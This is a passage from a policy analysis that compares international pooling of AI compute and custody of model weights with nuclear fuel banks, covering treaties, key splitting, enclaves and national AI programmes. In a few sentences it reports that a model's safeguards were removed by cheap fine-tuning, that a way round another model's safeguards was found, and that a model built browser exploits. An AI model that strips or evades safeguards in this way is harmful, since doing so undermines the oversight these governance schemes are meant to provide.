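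Allies would contribute money, chips, electricity and researchers, and some would merge their own frontier projects into the joint one. They would get access to the models and could withdraw if they disagreed with a decision, but the clusters would stay behind. Their position would be roughly that of Iran as a shareholder in Eurodif, although American allies have much better reason to trust the host.

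### Gathering chips at monitored sites

MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop frontier training altogether. It would forbid anyone to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

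The arithmetic supports the limit of 16 chips. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate in training, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would reach the approval threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban threshold. A secret project would therefore have to link many small clusters or hide a large one.

The arrangement resembles the two-lock plutonium store of the early 1980s because international monitors would control how chips are used without having to own them. Members could keep using existing AI models but would give up larger models and some kinds of research. The coalition could offer reluctant states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

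Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a similar halt using limits built into the chips, a worldwide chip register and production quotas. Their institution would ration compute but not supply any.

### How custody of weights could work

An institution could also store weights that someone else had trained. Belfield and Gomes describe several of the necessary tools, though mostly for controlling chips. Put together, they would work like this:

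1. The developer encrypts the weights, deposits the encrypted file and gives each participating state a share of the key.
2. The custodian's chips prove to those states that they are running the agreed software.
3. Enough states send their shares to a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave assembles the key and decrypts the model.
4. Users send requests over a network and receive only the answers. The custodian can log requests, refuse dangerous ones and cut off a user.

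The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key in 1979. Suppose that the key is 1,234 and that any two of three states should be able to recover it. The depositor picks a random slope, say 166, and draws the line

y = 1,234 + 166x.

Each state receives one of the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1,400, 1,566 and 1,732. Two points determine a line, so any two states can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. One state alone cannot, because a line through its single point could have any value at x = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

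A curve of higher degree raises the number of states that must agree to release a model. If any k of n states can release it, any n − k + 1 can block it. With five states and a threshold of three, any three can release the model and any three can block it. If all five must agree, one hostile state could block the access that the custodian was meant to guarantee.

The enclave is the least mature part. Gomes says most enclaves in use run on ordinary processors, and cites tests in which graphics chips ran models about 12 times as fast on average. In one system researchers examined, data also travelled unencrypted between the processor and the graphics chip. Gomes concludes that enclaves can protect small models now, but that frontier models need better security on the graphics chips.

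Even with a perfect enclave, the depositor could keep a copy of the weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no inspector could be sure that a developer had deleted every other copy. Gomes likens weights to the encryption software whose export the United States failed to control in the 1990s. A deposit could keep a model available to customers after its developer withdrew it, but could not take the model away from the developer. To hold the only copy, an institution would have to train the model itself and prevent theft.

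Belfield would let users access the allied project's models through an online service or, if security was good enough, send the weights to licensed bodies in each country. Sending weights is riskier than sending LEU, because a reactor uses up its fuel while a model remains intact however often it runs. A recipient could also remove a model's safeguards with further training, much as it could enrich LEU to weapons grade. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers removed an OpenAI model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Belfield therefore wants inspectors to monitor the licensed bodies for copying and dangerous retraining.

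### Public compute without a security bargain

Existing pools require much less of their users. The European Union and participating governments set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to buy supercomputers together. They share the cost and divide the computing time, which researchers and companies apply for by project. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, opened in September 2025. EuroHPC is a full custodian, since it owns or part-owns its machines, but its members remain free to build their own.

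India's government brokers access to computing power within the country. Under a programme approved in March 2024, private companies own the chips and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the programme covered about 38,000 chips, and users paid an average of around 65 rupees (roughly $0.75) an hour. The programme is meant to help India develop its own models, whereas a fuel guarantee is meant to reduce countries' need to develop their own uranium enrichment.

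International funding has lagged behind. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a global fund for AI, partly to pay for shared compute. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still seeking $3 billion for it in February 2026. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who organised the Paris AI summit of February 2025, had called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing in developing countries. At the summit, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion investment fund for European AI, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. That is 400 times as large as the fund Bouverot wanted. Von der Leyen has also proposed a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety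 Winter*.

### The declarations of November 2026

In the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, governments and companies agreed to pool knowledge, but the declaration does not provide for pooling compute or holding model weights. The published text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and faster warnings about serious incidents. The shared knowledge would go into a public repository that could hold testing tools and results. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, but they keep control over any shutdown.

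Two weeks later, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked the Security Council the next day for common baselines and independent oversight. He was proposing tasks for an inspectorate and did not call for a pool of compute or model weights.

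Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that other participants in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics chips. Xinhua does not mention anything the countries would have to promise in return. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said more generally that all countries should be able to develop, test and use AI as they choose.

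### What exists in December 2026

| Scheme | Role | What users or members accept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Custodian | Approval of each project | Funded and operating |
| India's subsidised chips | Broker | Eligibility rules | Funded and operating, within India |
| UN global fund for AI | Source of money | Not settled | Proposed, with a $3 billion target |
| Regional pools from the Barbados summit | Custodian | No conditions reported | Proposed |
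| Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement | Broker | Safety regulation and outside checks | On paper |
| Gomes's governed compute pools | Custodian | Monitored chips | On paper |
| MAGIC | Custodian | No frontier training of their own | On paper |
| Belfield's allied project | Custodian | American leadership and shared costs | On paper |
| MIRI's treaty | Monitor of chips | No frontier training by anyone | Draft text |

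No international body holds the weights of a frontier model. The funded schemes let users develop their own AI, so their popularity doesn't indicate whether access to shared compute would persuade a state to stop developing its own.

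## Whether pooled compute could replace national AI programmes

Evidence on whether pooled compute could persuade states to give up their own AI programmes must come from comparing compute with reactor fuel and from looking at what governments are trying to buy or build for themselves.

### Chips, centrifuges and fuel

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares making an AI model with making enriched uranium. Just as uranium is milled and then enriched, raw materials are made into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, inspectors could in principle monitor them, and their products have both peaceful and harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact. Uranium is the material being processed, while chips do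 the processing, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

A fuel bank supplies its customers with enriched uranium. A pool that rents out chips is more like a service that rents out time on centrifuges, because members can use the chips to train their own models. The equivalent of reactor fuel is a finished model that the pool runs for its members, and only some of the proposals would provide one.

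The comparison looked encouraging in 2024 partly because so few companies make advanced chips. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production have only one. But that count covers items such as machine tools and pressure gauges. Three companies dominate enrichment for export, and chip design is now about as concentrated. According to *AI chip production*, a dataset from the American research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

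The larger difference is in the governments behind the companies. A state that one enricher refuses can try others under French, Russian or British-German-Dutch control, but all three leading chip designers are American. The United States has also received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the US government cut off a customer, a guarantor of compute would have few other sources.

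### What inspectors could see

A large data centre is harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. Modern centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so a plant that fuels Holdren's 1,000-megawatt reactor draws less than 1 megawatt on average. Belfield projected that the largest training run of 2030 might need 5,000 megawatts, about 6,000 times as much. Outsiders can already track the construction of large data centres through satellite images and building permits, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes.

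Chips in transit are much harder to find. They are not radioactive, so border detectors that might catch nuclear material would miss them. Gomes reports that by December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. That was a small part of the trade. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's draft treaty, that is nearly 100,000 chips, four times as many as Europe's JUPITER contains.

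Inspectors would also learn less from a chip than from uranium. A uranium sample shows its enrichment level, which narrows the likely uses. But the same chips can run a translation service one day and train a model to attack computer networks the next. This is an argument for a pool, because an operator that runs the machines can log how each customer uses them.

### A stock that loses its place

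Suppose that a pool owned 1% of the world's capacity to run AI agents in mid-2025 and bought nothing more. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates from chip sales that this capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. The pool's share would have fallen to

1% / 4.6 = 0.22%,

about 22% of its starting share. A second year at the same rate would leave it with less than 0.05%. To keep its 1%, the pool would have had to buy new capacity equal to 3.6 times everything it owned at the start. Even if the price of capacity had halved in the meantime, an illustrative assumption, the purchases would have cost 1.8 times as much as the original pool.

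The pool's share shrinks more slowly when measured by raw computing speed. The world's total grew only 2.6 times on that measure over the same year, which would have left the pool with 38% of its starting share. Newer chips run models better than their raw speed suggests, so a pool of older chips falls behind faster at running agents than at plain arithmetic.

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and LEU in a sound cylinder keeps for decades. The bank in Kazakhstan held about three reloads in 2019 and should still hold three in 2036 if no one draws on it, so a single round of donations could pay for it. A compute pool would need new money every year. The $3 billion that the UN Secretary-General is seeking for AI would buy a share of compute that would soon shrink unless governments kept adding to the fund.

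A shrinking share hurts a government that wants to keep up with rivals much more than a health service that wants to translate patients' records, because translating them takes a fixed amount of work that old chips can still do. The old chips may even do it better over time. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years, while hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year. Much of the saving must have come from better models and software, which an ageing pool could also use.

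### Access that a supplier can withdraw

A supplier can switch off rented compute or a hosted model at once. The clearest case so far came on 12 June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier.

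Anthropic blocked every customer to be sure of complying with the US order, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. By November, it was releasing newer versions of Fable.

The customers had done nothing to cause the cut-off. Washington gave a security reason for it, so a guarantee that covered only political disputes might not have helped them. Canada's uranium embargo of 1977 raised the same difficulty. But when deliveries stop, a reactor keeps running on the fuel it has, often for a year or more, and its operator can keep spare fuel assemblies on site. Users of a hosted model cannot build up a similar reserve, because they cannot store answers to questions that have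 not come up yet.

| What the state receives | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | No | Years in a reactor, decades in storage |
| Rented compute or a hosted model | Yes, at once | Until the supplier or the contract ends access |
| Its own chips | Only if they need regular permission to run | Years, but newer chips soon outclass them |
| Downloaded weights | No | Indefinitely, but newer models overtake them |

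Instant control over compute is valuable to an overseer. A pool could cut off a member within minutes of catching it training a forbidden model, whereas the IAEA can only ask for delivered uranium back. But the same control worsens the fear of being cut off, which a supply guarantee is supposed to relieve. Letting members keep chips or model weights can reduce that fear, but it also weakens oversight.

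### Answers without the weights

LEU lets a state generate electricity without learning to enrich uranium. A hosted model is similar in that users receive its answers but not its weights. The separation between use and know-how is less complete than with fuel, because a user can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, while no one can learn to build a centrifuge from a supply of electricity.

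The answers themselves can also be dangerous. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The staff of a pool that hosted such a model would have to decide case by case which requests to allow, because a company testing its own software might ask for the same thing as an attacker. Buyers of uranium opposed this kind of case-by-case judgement in the Committee on Assurances of Supply.

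### What governments want from their own AI

More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), but only a handful have set aside money for national compute. Most governments therefore have no compute programme for a pool to replace, and an offer of pooled compute could change the plans of only a few, as with an offer of reactor fuel.

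Countries pursue national AI programmes for several reasons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied five countries and attributed the American and Chinese programmes mainly to national interest, which includes security and prosperity. It attributed France's to a wish for technological independence and Singapore's to cultural influence, and found all three motives in India.

A pool could serve economic uses well. Start-ups, universities and ministries mostly want enough chips at a low price, and do not much care who owns them. India's programme, which *Sovereign AI* (2025) puts at about $1.14 billion, includes subsidised compute. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, advises governments to ask which parts of AI are worth paying to control, since buyers usually have more alternatives than they think. She cites a McKinsey finding that alternative supplier countries exist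 for three-quarters of the trade that a few suppliers dominate. Advanced chips may well be among the goods that have no alternative supplier country.

A compute pool could also support models for national languages, provided that states can use it to train their own models and keep the weights. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes South Korean efforts to build language models that reflect the country's own account of its history. Singapore has developed models for the languages of South-East Asia, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN is developing Arabic ones. Adapting an existing model to a language takes far less compute than training a frontier model, so these projects could continue under most of the proposed limits. A single shared model would be a weaker substitute, because a government that objects to foreign accounts of its history may also object to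 an account agreed by a committee.

Control is harder to supply. A workshop held by Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment five days after the June order concluded that most governments don't expect to build everything themselves. They want to be able to act on their own choices, and they combine foreign access with domestic capacity in case that access fails, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Companies sell products to meet this demand, including Nvidia, which offers "AI factories" (data centres built for AI) in more than 25 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. But Stanford researchers found that such products often rearrange a country's dependence without ending it, CIO Dive reports. A pool would do the same, though it could give members a vote over who loses access, which Nvidia's customers don't have.

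Military advantage is the motive that a pool could hardly serve. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that states will compete over AI as an instrument of national power, and that those without their own will be at a disadvantage. A defence ministry would not send its targeting data to machines that foreign inspectors monitor, and the pool would probably refuse to accept the data. A government with this aim would keep a national programme however much compute the pool offered.

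### Models that come without conditions

States can already download capable AI without making any commitments in return. The June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reports that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The gap was wider in hacking and other cybersecurity skills, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sastry and colleagues had warned that published weights could undermine controls on compute, a problem with no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. Published weights let anyone skip the expensive work of training, whereas published facts about bomb design seldom give a state a bomb because it still has to make the fissile material.

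A country that downloads a model also needs chips to run it for many people. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI uses. Smaller models can run on ordinary servers, and Chinese companies sell models and hardware together. CSET reports that Zhipu AI, for example, markets its models with hardware that buyers install on their own premises, and lists Malaysia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among the countries that can host AI this way. These countries would still depend on China for replacements and upgrades.

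Downloadable models limit what a pool can ask for in return for access. Let V be the value to a state of the pool's best models, D the value of the best model it can download, and r the chance that the pool will keep supplying it. If the pool fails, the state can fall back on the downloaded model. The state therefore gains by joining only if

r(V − D) > K,

where K is the cost of the promises it must make. Suppose, with invented figures, that V is 100, D is 85 and r is 80%. The pool can then ask for promises that cost the state up to 12. If the closed models pulled far ahead and D fell to 40, it could ask for up to 48. The Stanford workshop treated the future size of this gap as a central uncertainty in national strategies.

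Downloadable models also make it safer to rely on a pool. A government that keeps a recent one on its own machines loses four months of progress if someone cuts off its access to the pool, which is much less serious than a power station shutting down for lack of fuel. These models already provide part of what a guarantor would, so a pool would not need to hold its own reserve for most everyday uses.

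### For and against a pool

The best argument for a pool is that it could offer most states computing capacity they will never build alone. An enrichment plant costs about $1 billion, which a middle-income country can afford if it is determined to have one. Belfield expected frontier training to require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, so India's whole programme would cover well under 1% of it. Sharing would also reduce waste. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tabassi (2026) warns that separate national programmes can duplicate one another or leave governments with investments they cannot use, and recommends alliances that manage dependence instead. The short life of chips would help hold a pool together, because a member that left and took its machines would soon fall behind.

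However, a state does not reassure other governments by promising to give up a programme it could not afford. The programmes that worry them are mostly in the United States and China, which have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022. If every other state gave up its programme, that would affect at most the remaining 18%. Either power might join a pool to restrain the other, but its motive would then be security, as in an arms control treaty, and assured access to compute would add little incentive.

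Opponents can also cite the June order as proof that access through an American supplier lasts only as long as Washington allows. According to Stanford FSI, foreign governments reacted more to the discovery that the United States held a "kill switch" than to the danger in the models. Export controls on chips have had a similar effect in China, where developers increasingly use Huawei's chips. A state that joined a pool and dissolved its own teams would need a long time to rebuild them, much as a state that had forgone enrichment would need years to build a plant.

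Careful design could answer part of this objection. A pool could spread its machines over several host countries, choose chips that need no permission from their maker to run, and let each member keep the weights it trained. If a supplier then stopped deliveries, the pool would do as much work after a year as before, even though its share of world capacity had fallen to about a fifth. Members would have that year to find other chips. But the supplier would have to agree to sell chips on those terms, giving up the control that makes some governments willing to export them.

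A smaller bargain looks more realistic. Participants in the Stanford workshop suggested that the United States could offer countries assured access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. Even a country content with downloadable models may want frontier models for a few demanding tasks. It would give up far less by promising to test models or protect weights from theft than by closing its own programme. But the participants thought that many governments do not trust American assurances, that countries with nothing the United States wants have little to bargain with, and that poorer countries worry less about catastrophic AI than about losing jobs.
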